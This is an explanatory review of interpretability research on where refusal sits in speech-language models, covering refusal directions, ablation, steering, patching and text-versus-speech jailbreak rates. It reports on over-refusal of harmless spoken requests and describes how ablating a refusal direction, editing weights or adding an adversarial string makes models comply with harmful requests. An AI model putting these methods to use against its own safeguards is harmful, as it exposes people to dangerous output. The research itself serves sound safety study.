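# Where refusal sits inside speech-language models: the evidence from mechanistic interpretability

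## What is a speech-language model, and how does it come to refuse spoken requests?

A speech-language model is a language model that takes audio as input, so a person can ask it a question aloud. Developers usually build one by attaching an audio component to an existing text language model. Researchers also call these systems large audio-language models or audio LLMs, and omni-modal models if they take images and video as well. Like text chatbots, they refuse some requests, such as requests for instructions on making a weapon.

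Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by how its parts work. For refusal, that means finding the parts that determine whether a model answers or refuses. Most of the work on speech dates from 2025 and 2026. It could help a developer whose voice assistant has stopped refusing decide whether to look at the audio component or the underlying text model.

### From the sound wave to the first word

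When someone speaks a harmful request, a microphone records a waveform, a series of air-pressure readings. Software converts the waveform into a spectrogram, which gives the strength of each frequency band over time. The audio encoder, a neural network, then turns the spectrogram into a sequence of feature vectors, each a list of numbers describing a short slice of sound. Many developers take this encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's family of speech-recognition models. *Whisper-AuT* (2026) reports that the largest version's encoder has 32 layers, reads 128 frequency bands in 30-second windows, and uses vectors of 1,280 numbers.

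Whisper produces 50 vectors per second of audio, a much higher rate than text. *Competitive Audio-Language Models with Data-Efficient Single-Stage Training on Public Data* (2025) describes a simple pooling layer that merges neighbouring vectors and halves the rate to 25. Our five-second request then takes about 125 vectors, while the typed version might need 15.

The next component, the projector (some papers say connector or interface), is usually a small module that maps each audio vector into the input space of the text model, or backbone. The backbone normally takes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector. The projector's output goes into the same sequence as the vectors for any typed text, so no component has to produce a transcript.

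Inside the backbone, every position in the sequence has a running vector, the residual stream. In Qwen-7B, the backbone that *Qwen-Audio* (2023) describes, this vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream on entering layer $\ell$, and $a_\ell$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions. The term $m_\ell$ is the contribution of the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. An MLP consists of thousands of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the vector and adds its own fixed vector in proportion to the response. Because layers only add to the residual stream, what layer 10 adds is still available to layer 20 unless something in between cancels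 it. The same property lets a researcher add or subtract a vector at a chosen layer and see how the output changes.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and uses those scores to pick the first token of its reply. That token is often a good sign of whether the model is refusing. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, found that all 300 refusals in a set of stored replies from Qwen2.5-Omni opened with "I'm", while none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I". However, a reply can open agreeably and still contain nothing harmful.

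### Cascades and the main variants

An older way to build a voice assistant is the cascade, in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a text model responds to it. The text model decides whether to refuse from the words alone, because the transcript leaves out everything else in the speech. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested requests that are harmless from an adult but call for caution from a child, such as how to use a power drill. When the prompt stated in writing that the speaker was a child, the safest of three text models warned or declined in 92.5% of cases. When only the voice indicated that the speaker was a child, the speech-language model Gemini-3-Pro did so in 39.5% of cases and GPT-4o-Audio in none. So although a speech-language model receives the voice as well as the words, it often refuses or complies as if it had only a transcript.

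Speech-language models differ mainly in the components between the audio input and the backbone. Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio is close to the plain design described above. According to the *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (2024), the model's encoder is initialized from Whisper-large-v3 and outputs one vector for every 40 milliseconds of audio, the backbone is Qwen-7B, and the full model has 8.2 billion parameters.

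Qwen2.5-Omni, a later model from the same company, also handles images and video and has a 28-layer backbone, Qwen2.5-7B. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) describes the model's front end as a "pass-through" that sends Whisper's output to the backbone almost unchanged. Foo and Lee mention a projector in the same model, so it has at least a thin one. NVIDIA's Audio Flamingo 3 uses the same backbone with a different Whisper variant and a two-layer projector, which Roh and colleagues believe removes much of the acoustic detail. Moonshot AI's Kimi-Audio has two encoders, one of which reduces speech to a limited set of codes that keep the content but lose most of the speaker's individual sound.

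Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 are both built on Llama 3.1, Meta's text model. DeSTA2.5 differs from the others in this group because its developers froze the backbone, leaving the text model unchanged, and feed it a transcript along with condensed audio features. This makes its design about halfway to a cascade.

Pairs of models that share a backbone but differ in front end are useful to experimenters. Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 are one such pair, and Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 are another. The field lacks variety in encoders, however. Roh and colleagues studied three models, all with encoders from the Whisper family, and knew of no widely adopted alternative among competitive models with safety training. Qwen3-Omni's encoder is also Whisper-like, although its developers trained it from scratch on 20 million hours of audio.

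### Where refusal comes from

After pretraining, a language model continues text and has no particular tendency to refuse. Developers add this tendency through further training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on example replies, including refusals of harmful requests. In preference training, they show it pairs of replies to the same request and adjust it to favour the better one; direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method. The training data are mostly text. In *Omni-SafetyBench*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025) looked for safety datasets to train omni-modal models and found only text datasets and datasets that pair images with text.

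Developers usually add speech after this stage. They train the model further to follow spoken instructions and hope that it will also refuse harmful ones. Roh and colleagues argue that it does, but only weakly, because refusal of speech is a by-product of text training that no spoken safety data has reinforced. Their three models gave harmful answers to between 0.2% and 7.7% of one set of harmful spoken requests, so refusal works well enough under ordinary conditions. It is harder to tell how well this account fits a given model. Qwen2-Audio, for example, went through DPO after learning speech, and that training could have included refusals of spoken requests.

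Refusal may carry over from text to speech only in part, because audio vectors need not match the vectors of the corresponding words, and training a model to understand spoken requests does not guarantee that the backbone will refuse harmful ones. In a small experiment by Pan and colleagues, MiniCPM-o 2.6 gave harmful answers to 15.6% of typed harmful requests and 15.1% of fully spoken ones, but to 49.8% when the harmful phrase was spoken and the rest typed. DPO on a text-only safety set cut the rate to 5.7% for typed requests and, although the set contained no audio, to 26.8% for mixed ones.

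Fine-tuning on image-and-text examples, with no audio, lowered the mixed rate further, to 16.9%. If sound itself were the obstacle, images should not have helped much. Perhaps the model lacked practice at refusing a request split between typed text and an attachment of any kind, though the two training sets also differ in other ways.

### The same requests, typed and spoken

The answer boundary separates the requests a model answers from those it refuses, either in its behaviour or in its activations. A jailbreak is an input altered so that the model answers a harmful request, for example by wrapping the request in a role-play. Over-refusal is the opposite error, in which the model refuses a harmless request, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a process. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) measured over-refusal in twelve speech-language models, using alarming-sounding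 speech that background noise made harmless. Rates ranged from 17.8% for Qwen2-Audio to 66.2% for a Gemini 2.5 model. Any method meant to strengthen refusal has to pass this kind of test too, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests.

The cleanest recent comparison for harmful requests comes from Wang and colleagues, who gave each model the same items as text and as speech. The table shows the percentage of English requests each model refused. Each jailbreak is a single message.

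| Model | Plain, text | Plain, speech | Jailbreak, text | Jailbreak, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4 | 98.5 | 78.0 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0 | 98.2 | 43.6 | 44.2 |
| MiMo-Audio | 93.3 | 94.3 | 22.5 | 45.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89.3 | 92.2 | 17.4 | 47.7 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5 | 92.1 | 24.3 | 29.4 |

Speaking instead of typing hardly changes how often models refuse plain requests, though the two Gemini models refuse more often in speech. Jailbreaks weaken refusal far more than the switch to speech does, and they tend to weaken it more in text, except in Kimi-Audio. Wang and colleagues suggest that models give longer, more detailed replies to text and short refusals to speech.

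Older results look worse for speech. *JALMBench* (2025) put 246 harmful requests to twelve models and found an average attack success rate (the share of requests that got a harmful answer) of 17.0% for text and 21.5% for speech. Two models account for the higher speech average. LLaMA-Omni went from 9.6% in text to 58.9% in speech and VITA-1.0 from 12.6% to 41.5%, while Qwen2-Audio barely changed, from 6.9% to 7.3%. The ten models other than LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0 averaged a lower rate for speech (15.8%) than for text (18.2%).

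That reversal does not prove safety either. Much of it comes from Spirit LM, whose rate fell from 56.1% to 27.2% but which answered fewer than one in ten spoken multiple-choice questions correctly. A model that can't follow a request will seldom give a harmful answer to it. Pan and colleagues therefore count only the requests a model understood. Of those, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni gave harmful answers to 17.3% of typed and 14.9% of spoken requests. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) also found that the direction of the difference depends on the model, with Phi4 giving somewhat more toxic replies to audio and Qwen2 to text.

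These differences are weak evidence that one design is better than another. *JALMBench* uses them to favour models that cut speech into discrete tokens and feed those to the backbone as if they were words, mainly citing GLM-4-Voice, with rates of 18.7% in text and 19.5% in speech. But Qwen2-Audio, which uses an ordinary encoder, has an even smaller gap between text and speech, and lower rates in both. *JALMBench* also reports 26.4% elsewhere for GLM-4-Voice on the same spoken requests, which would widen that model's gap to nearly eight points.

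Almost all of this speech is synthetic, which seems to matter little for refusal rates. When six volunteers recorded the *JALMBench* requests, the average attack success rate was 21.5%, compared with 22.1% for the standard synthetic voice. It is less certain whether synthetic speech affects what happens inside the models, because the interpretability studies have hardly used human recordings. Nearly all the studies also score the text a model writes, even if the model can reply aloud, so they provide little evidence about spoken refusals.

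### Two hypotheses

Foo and Lee contrast two possible explanations of how a model refuses a spoken request. In the first, refusal depends on the audio front end (the encoder and projector), where harmful speech would produce a distinctive signal that causes the backbone to refuse. In the second, the front end only delivers the content, and refusal depends on mechanisms the backbone learned from training on text. Both explanations require the front end, since a model can't refuse a request that never reaches it.

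The near-equal refusal rates for text and speech are consistent with refusal being inherited from the backbone. LLaMA-Omni, however, refuses most typed requests but answers more than half of the same requests when spoken. This could mean that refusal of spoken requests sits in the front end, or that the projector's output carries enough of the content for the backbone to answer but doesn't trigger its inherited refusal. Refusal rates can't distinguish between these hypotheses. Foo and Lee instead removed selected directions from the activations of five models, and the large effects were in the backbone.

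## How do researchers find the part of a model that controls refusal?

Foo and Lee used methods that other researchers had developed on text models. Most of these methods start by running the model on harmful requests it refuses and harmless requests it answers, and recording the activations from both. A researcher can then look for differences between the two sets, or change the activations while the model runs and see whether it still refuses. A difference alone doesn't show that it causes refusal, so the evidence for where refusal sits comes mainly from experiments that change the activations.

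### Measuring refusal with one number

The most reliable way to measure refusal is to let the model write its full reply and have a person or a classifier judge it. This is slow when researchers have to test dozens of layers on hundreds of requests, so they often look only at the model's scores for the first token.

Call the score, or logit, of token $t$ at that point $z_t$. Foo and Lee choose a set $\mathcal{R}$ of words that tend to open a refusal, such as "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", and a set $\mathcal{C}$ of words that tend to open an answer, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly". The refusal margin is

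$$G = \log \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_t}$$

Each term is a log-sum-exp, which combines the scores of a set of tokens into one number. A token's probability is proportional to $e^{z_t}$, so $G$ is the logarithm of the refusal openers' total probability divided by the compliance openers' total probability. At $G = 0$ the two sets are equally likely. At $G = 1.5$ a refusal opener is about 4.5 times as likely as a compliance opener, and when $G$ is negative a compliance opener is more likely.

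*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier version of this score, which compared the refusal openers with every other token in the vocabulary instead of a list of compliance openers. Both scores can be wrong, since "I" could also begin "I'd be happy to help". Foo and Lee compared the sign of $G$ with labels for 180 full replies from Qwen2.5-Omni, and the two agreed on 81%. Agreement rose to 97% when $G$ was above 3 or below −3, but was only 70% for replies written after an intervention, where $G$ was mostly near zero. Researchers therefore still have to check the full replies to know whether an intervention changed the model's behaviour.

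### Reading activations: probes and cluster plots

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from an activation whether the request was harmful. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers and compares it with a threshold. Researchers often report its quality as the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one.

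Researchers can also compare activations visually with a cluster plot. They reduce each request's activation at a given layer to two numbers, for instance with principal component analysis, and plot it as a dot. If harmful and harmless requests form separate clusters, their activations differ at that layer.

Neither method shows what the difference consists of or whether the model uses it. Foo and Lee used natural commands as harmful requests but generated the harmless ones from templates, so a probe could tell them apart by detecting the templates. They also found an early layer in Qwen2.5-Omni where harmful and harmless requests separate almost perfectly, but removing the difference there hardly changes the refusal margin.

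### Removing and adding a direction

The usual way to get from a difference to an intervention is the difference-in-means method. At a chosen layer, the researcher averages the activations over the harmful requests to get $\mu_H$ and over the harmless ones to get $\mu_B$. The refusal direction is the difference, scaled to length 1:

$$r = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_B}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_B \rVert}$$

The researcher also has to choose a position in the sequence, normally at or near the end of the prompt, because the vector at the last position before the reply determines the reply's first token. The projector of a speech-language model has no such position, so Foo and Lee instead average over all the audio vectors in a clip.

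For any activation $x$, the dot product $x \cdot r$ measures how far $x$ extends along the direction. Ablation removes that part:

$$x_\perp = x - (x \cdot r)\,r$$

This also shortens the vector. Foo and Lee multiply $x_\perp$ by $\lVert x \rVert / \lVert x_\perp \rVert$ to restore the original length, so that a change in $G$ doesn't come simply from a weaker activation. Steering adds the direction instead:

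$$x' = x + k\,r$$

A positive $k$ moves the activation towards the harmful average, and a negative $k$ moves it away. Foo and Lee set $k$ to the distance between the two averages.

For example, imagine a residual stream with two numbers instead of thousands. Activations average (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (2, 0), which scaled to length 1 gives $r = (1, 0)$. Suppose the later layers turn an activation $(x_1, x_2)$ into a margin of $G = 2x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 4$.

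| Request | Intervention | Activation | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | None | (2.5, 1) | 1.5 |
| Harmful | Ablate r | (0, 1) | −3.5 |
| Harmful | Ablate r, restore length | (0, 2.69) | −2.65 |
| Harmless | None | (1.2, 1) | −1.1 |
| Harmless | Add 2r | (3.2, 1) | 2.9 |

Ablation turns a refusal into an answer. Restoring the activation's original length weakens the effect slightly, because it scales up the second coordinate, which also contributes to $G$. Ablation sets the first coordinate to 0, which overshoots the average of 1 for harmless requests. Setting it to 1 instead would lower $G$ only to −1.5.

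If the later layers used some other coordinate instead of $x_1$, a probe on $x_1$ would still separate the two groups, but removing $x_1$ would change nothing. So ablation can test whether a direction is necessary for refusal, while a probe can't. Steering tests whether adding the direction is sufficient to cause a refusal when nothing else about the request changes.

Any large enough disturbance might stop a model from refusing, so researchers repeat the ablation with random directions. This test is easy to pass because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically captures only about 1/64 of a vector's length, so removing it changes the vector very little. Foo and Lee added a harder control, a direction fitted between two groups of harmless requests.

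The researchers also tested whether restoring what they had removed would bring refusal back. In this test, which they call scalar rescue, they record $x \cdot r$ for a request, ablate the direction $r$, and then add back $(x \cdot r)\,r$. If refusal returns, the ablation stopped it by removing this component and not by breaking something else.

### Swapping activations between two runs

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the matching activation from another run. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrate it with two requests that differ in one word, one for the steps to build a bomb and the other for the steps to build a cake.

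Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs. For refusal, the researcher would start with a clean run on the harmful request, which the model refuses, and save its activations. Next comes a corrupted run on the harmless request, which the model answers. ("Clean" only means that the behaviour under study occurs.) The last run uses the harmless request again, but with one component's activation overwritten by the saved one. With $G$ as the measure, the result is

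$$\text{recovery} = \frac{G_{\text{patched}} - G_{\text{corrupted}}}{G_{\text{clean}} - G_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If $G$ is 6 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, recovery is 5/10, so the patched component restores half the difference.

Researchers can also do the swap in reverse, putting activations from the harmless run into the harmful one. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use "denoising" for patching clean activations into a corrupted run and "noising" for the reverse. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the component is necessary for that behaviour.

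Noising and denoising can identify different components in the same model. Suppose a model refuses only when one component has detected a dangerous object and another has detected a request for instructions. Breaking either one stops the refusal, so noising finds both. Restoring just one in a run that lacks both doesn't bring the refusal back, so denoising finds neither. If either component were enough to cause a refusal, only denoising would find them.

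| Method | What the researcher does | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Probe or cluster plot | Reads activations without changing them | The information is present |
| Ablation | Removes a direction during a harmful request | The direction is necessary |
| Noising | Puts a harmless activation into a harmful run | The component is necessary |
| Steering | Adds a direction during a harmless request | The direction is sufficient |
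| Denoising | Puts a harmful activation into a harmless run | The component is sufficient |

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations. A patched activation comes from a real run, so it is less likely to put the model in a state it never normally enters. Patching also does not detect what the two prompts have in common. Both example requests are in English and ask for a list of steps, so patching will not pick out components that deal only with language or format.

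### One direction in text models

Most later work on refusal starts from a study in which Arditi and colleagues combined the difference-in-means direction, ablation and steering. They tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. For each model, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a candidate direction at every layer and at several positions just before the reply.

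They then used 32 more harmful and 32 more harmless instructions to pick one candidate direction per model. They chose the direction whose removal most lowered the refusal score on harmful instructions, provided that adding it made the model refuse harmless ones and removing it barely changed the model's other outputs. They excluded the last fifth of the layers because a direction there might simply correspond to the token "I". Removing such a direction would stop the model from writing that word without affecting what leads to a refusal.

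When researchers removed the chosen direction at every layer and every position, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions began to comply. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not give any because yoga can be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues also made the removal permanent by editing the models' weights, and measured the attack success rate on 159 harmful requests. For three Qwen models, the rate rose from 7.0–9.5% to 78.0–84.3%. For three Llama 2 models, the rate after editing was 61.0–79.9% without their default system prompt, a standing set of instructions placed before the user's message, but only 4.4–22.6% with it. This prompt contains safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that its wording did not fully explain the difference.

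The edit did little other damage. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five of these models. That test covers topics such as conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to what models refuse to discuss.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers examined one jailbreak on one model, Qwen 1.8B. Adding a meaningless-looking string to a harmful request stopped the model from refusing. The string also reduced the activation's similarity to the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests. The eight attention heads that normally contributed most to the direction attended to the string instead of the request. A random string of the same length had no such effect. This suggests that a jailbreak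 can work by suppressing the refusal direction, though one string on one small model can't show how common that is.

Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and do not claim to know what the direction represents. It could represent refusal, harm or danger, or something with no simple name. They also can't tell which layer matters, because they ablate the direction at every layer at once. Foo and Lee instead ablate it at one layer per run. This lets them compare layers, but later layers may write the direction back.

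### One direction or several?

Later studies consistently find that a single direction can switch refusal on and off in many text models, but their results differ on whether it is the only such direction and how much of refusal it controls.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 types of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The types included refusals of unsafe requests, of requests the model lacks the ability to carry out, and of requests too vague to answer. In Gemma 2, the cosine similarity between pairs of directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The directions differed in how they made the model refuse, such as with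 a moral objection or a statement that it has no body.

Part of this similarity may come from how strongly the researchers steered the models. At the strengths used for the main results, most of the directions made the models refuse more than 90% of harmless requests, which leaves little room for differences between directions. The researchers also report the same trade-off at weaker strengths, which is better evidence for the similarity.

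Ablation separated the directions more clearly. On a pooled set of requests that the models normally refuse, removing a single type's direction turned between 0.9% and 73.5% of Qwen's refusals into non-refusals, depending on the type. In Gemma 2, no single type's direction reached 15%. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 types raised the figure to 87.1% in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama 3 and 81.1% in Gemma 2. This is still one direction, so the result fits a modified version of the original claim, that one direction can control most refusals if it is computed from varied enough examples. It is puzzling that removing the safety direction affected only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals on the pooled set, because Joad and colleagues write that removing it makes safety refusals collapse.

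*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes sets of directions that form a cone. Its method searches for basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_n$ at right angles to one another such that every combination

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

also controls refusal. Tests on 256 directions sampled from each cone supported cones of up to five dimensions in the models studied, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. If removing any one of five perpendicular directions stops a refusal, the other four can't be enough to sustain it, which resembles the case in which a model needs several components at once.

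Different steering directions may also act through mostly the same connections between a model's components. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, compared steered and unsteered runs of the same prompts to find the connections that carry the steering effect. In three text models, about a tenth of the connections after the steering layer reproduced 85% of the effect. In two of the models, they also compared three steering vectors, one computed by difference-in-means and two trained. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their sets of connections overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and the set found with one vector also worked for the others.

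Some overlap is likely because all three vectors entered the model at the same layer. But random sets of connections twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect, so size alone doesn't explain the overlap. A low cosine similarity between the refusal directions for speech and text is therefore weak evidence that the two rely on separate mechanisms.

Sparse autoencoders show in more detail what the directions share. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, each with its own direction. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the text that activates it most. Joad and colleagues found that their 11 directions shared a small core of features, along with others specific to a topic or a style of refusing.

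Yeo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They chose 20 features per request by combining similarity to the refusal direction with a fast approximation of patching. Reversing the sign of those features made the models give harmful answers. When they repeated the search for seven categories of harm, 7 features in Gemma and 10 in Llama appeared in every category. Changing these shared features produced more harmful answers than changing the category-specific ones, even in the category those specific features came from.

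Yeo and colleagues interpret the category-specific features as signs of harm that feed into the common refusal features, which would make harm and refusal partly separate. In their main comparison of methods, they tested the features on the same requests they had used to select them, so the results are better evidence about mechanism than about how well the features would work on new requests.

The number of directions needed to control refusal may depend on why the model refuses. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals that come from safety training with refusals of harmless questions when the model is instructed to refuse everything. It tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. One direction was enough to cause or stop safety refusals, and adding more brought little improvement.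 For instructed refusals, even five were not enough. Removing them had little effect in Llama, while in Qwen it altered refusal but also made many replies incoherent.

The comparison is not quite even, because Wang and colleagues built the safety directions from activations at the end of harmful and harmless requests, but the general ones from activations at the end of complete refusing and agreeing replies. A vector that distinguishes finished replies may work poorly for changing a decision that the model makes before it starts writing. Failing to find five suitable directions with standard methods also doesn't prove that none exist.

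All of these studies used models that reply directly. Reasoning models write a chain of thought, a passage of working, before the final answer. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. When they steered against refusal but kept the original chain of thought, the model complied with 39% of requests. Deleting the chain of thought raised this to 70%, and letting the model write a new one while they steered raised it to 94%. When they stopped steering but kept the new chains of thought, compliance was 48%.

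So in this model refusal depends partly on the written reasoning, and an intervention on activations is fully effective only if it also changes the reasoning. This result comes from a single model in an unusual situation, where it was given reasoning that contradicts its activations. Refusals were also hard to measure. Among 50 replies that Yang and colleagues labelled by hand, a search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" recognised only 36% of the refusals. The first-token margin $G$ would be no better suited to a model whose first tokens belong to its reasoning.

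The single direction has worked well for controlling how direct-reply models refuse harmful requests. It is less convincing as a description of how refusal works, because quite different directions can have the same effect.

### What patching can't show

A patching result depends on which two prompts are compared. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching from a sentence about the Louvre finds components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds components that handle the language. Similarly, a researcher who patches between a request about a bomb and one about a cake may find components that represent the dangerous object, even if they play no part in refusal. Testing several kinds of pair helps, but the result still applies only to the kinds of prompt tested.

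Results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda compared two methods on 145 pairs of prompts while studying how GPT-2 XL, an older text model, recalls facts. One method added random noise to the vectors of the prompt's subject, and the other replaced the subject with a similar one. With noise, the effect of restoring a group of neighbouring MLP layers peaked clearly around layer 16. This peak was two to five times as high as the one with replacement, which was hardly visible. They suspect that noise puts the model in an abnormal state and recommend replacement.

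The choice of measure can also affect the conclusion. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Differences between logits, such as $G$, avoid this problem. However, an intervention that only damages the model tends to make all tokens more equally likely, which pulls a large positive $G$ towards zero and can look like a loss of refusal. Checking the individual scores helps, but checking whether the model now writes a coherent answer is better.

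Self-repair is a harder problem, because it can hide a component that matters. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite that paper for an estimate that compensation replaces about 70% of what is lost. A component that normally adds 10 to a logit would then seem to add only 3. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested individual attention heads in Pythia-1B, a small research model, on a million tokens of text. Many heads showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied between texts.

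Joad and colleagues cite a study that found refusal features that stay dormant until researchers suppress earlier ones. So if ablation at one layer has little effect, the layer may be unimportant, or later layers may have made up for the loss. One way to check is to remove directions at several layers together.

A large effect at a layer doesn't show that the model computes refusal there. By layer 16, the residual stream contains the results of all the earlier layers, so replacing it replaces everything they contributed. Foo and Lee therefore say that their method finds where the refusal margin depends on a direction, not where the model computes refusal.

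### Patching a spoken prompt

Swapping activations between two prompts is harder with speech than with text. Typed prompts can have the same number of tokens, so their positions line up, but two recordings rarely match in this way, and a single spoken word covers several audio positions.

In *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) used causal tracing, a form of denoising patching, to study factual recall rather than refusal. They tested SpiritLM, which cuts speech into discrete tokens and feeds them to a Llama 2 backbone. They took prompts such as "The capital of Italy is", produced spoken versions with a speech synthesiser, and kept the ones that the model completed correctly. They then added noise to the subject of the sentence and restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought back the right answer.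 For the spoken prompts, they used alignment software to identify which speech tokens belonged to the subject.

Modica and colleagues report results for 754 prompts. With typed input, SpiritLM behaved almost exactly like its backbone. Restoring activations had strong effects at the subject, especially in the middle MLP layers, and at the last position in the upper layers. With spoken input, the effects were much weaker and more spread out, though some remained around the subject. They conclude that the mechanism for recalling facts carries over only partly from text to speech.

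The size of the gap is uncertain. The researchers measured the raw change in the probability of the right answer, without dividing it by the difference between the clean and corrupted runs as the recovery formula does. If the model was less confident about spoken prompts, the measured effects for speech would be smaller for that reason alone. A spoken subject also spans more tokens than a typed one, so restoring one token may restore a smaller share of the information. They also corrupted the prompts with noise, which Zhang and Nanda advise against.

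SpiritLM also understood speech very poorly in *JALMBench*. A model that converts speech into continuous vectors and understands it well might use more of its backbone's knowledge. Still, the study gives a reason not to assume that a mechanism found with typed input works equally well for speech, even when both pass through the same backbone.

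## Does refusal of a spoken request depend on the audio front end or on the language model?

Foo and Lee tested this by removing directions in five speech-language models, both at the interface where audio enters the backbone and at individual layers inside the backbone. Removals at the interface should weaken refusal if it depends on the front end, while the large effects should appear inside the backbone if the backbone learned refusal from text. The largest effects were in the middle and later layers of the backbone, and removals at the interface did almost nothing. This favours the backbone, but less decisively than the difference in effect sizes suggests, because Foo and Lee measured the effects differently at the two places.

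### How Foo and Lee set up the comparison

The study used 588 pairs of synthetic speech clips in 14 categories. Each pair contained a harmful request and a harmless one. For four of the five models, Foo and Lee computed directions from some categories and measured their effect on others. A direction that only captured talk of weapons should have little effect on requests about fraud, so an effect on new categories suggests that the direction captures something more general than a single topic. It could still be a difference common to every category, such as the templated phrasing of the harmless requests.

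The five models were Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3, Ultravox, DeSTA2.5 and Voxtral. They are built on text models from three families, so a pattern that holds in all five is unlikely to be specific to one company's text model.

In each model, Foo and Lee computed a separate difference-in-means direction at the interface and at each backbone layer they tested. They removed one direction per run, restored the activation's length and recorded the change in the refusal margin:

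$$\Delta G = G_{\text{ablated}} - G_{\text{unablated}}$$

A negative $\Delta G$ means the removal made a refusal less likely. Because $G$ is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, the removal multiplies the odds of a refusal opener over a compliance opener by $e^{\Delta G}$. The basic control was to repeat the removal with random directions.

### Results in Qwen2.5-Omni

Foo and Lee studied Qwen2.5-Omni in the most detail. The table shows how much each intervention changed the margin on harmful spoken requests, and the corresponding change in the odds of a refusal opener.

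| Intervention | Change in G | Odds of a refusal opener |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the layer-17 direction | −9.19 | Fall about 9,800-fold |
| Remove the layer-16 direction | −7.10 | Fall about 1,200-fold |
| Remove the directions at layers 8 to 15 together | −6.01 | Fall about 400-fold |
| Set the encoder's output to zero (16 clips) | −4.7 | Fall about 110-fold |
| Remove 16 dimensions at the projector | −0.14 | Fall by 13% |
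| Remove the layer-8 direction | −0.10 | Fall by 10% |
| Remove one direction at the projector | −0.013 | Fall by 1% |

Removing a single direction at layer 16 changes the margin more than 500 times as much as removing one at the projector. Foo and Lee also removed up to 16 dimensions at once at the projector, in case its signal was spread over several directions. Even this changed the margin only 2% as much as removing the single direction at layer 16.

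Zeroing the encoder's output shows that the model uses the audio, which both explanations predict. This deletes the whole request, yet it lowers the margin less than deleting one direction at layer 16. Some of the gap may be chance, because the encoder test used only 16 clips. A model that receives no usable audio might also begin "I'm sorry, I didn't catch that", and both "I" and "Sorry" count as refusal openers. Removing the direction at layer 16 may also push the activation beyond where a harmless request would put it.

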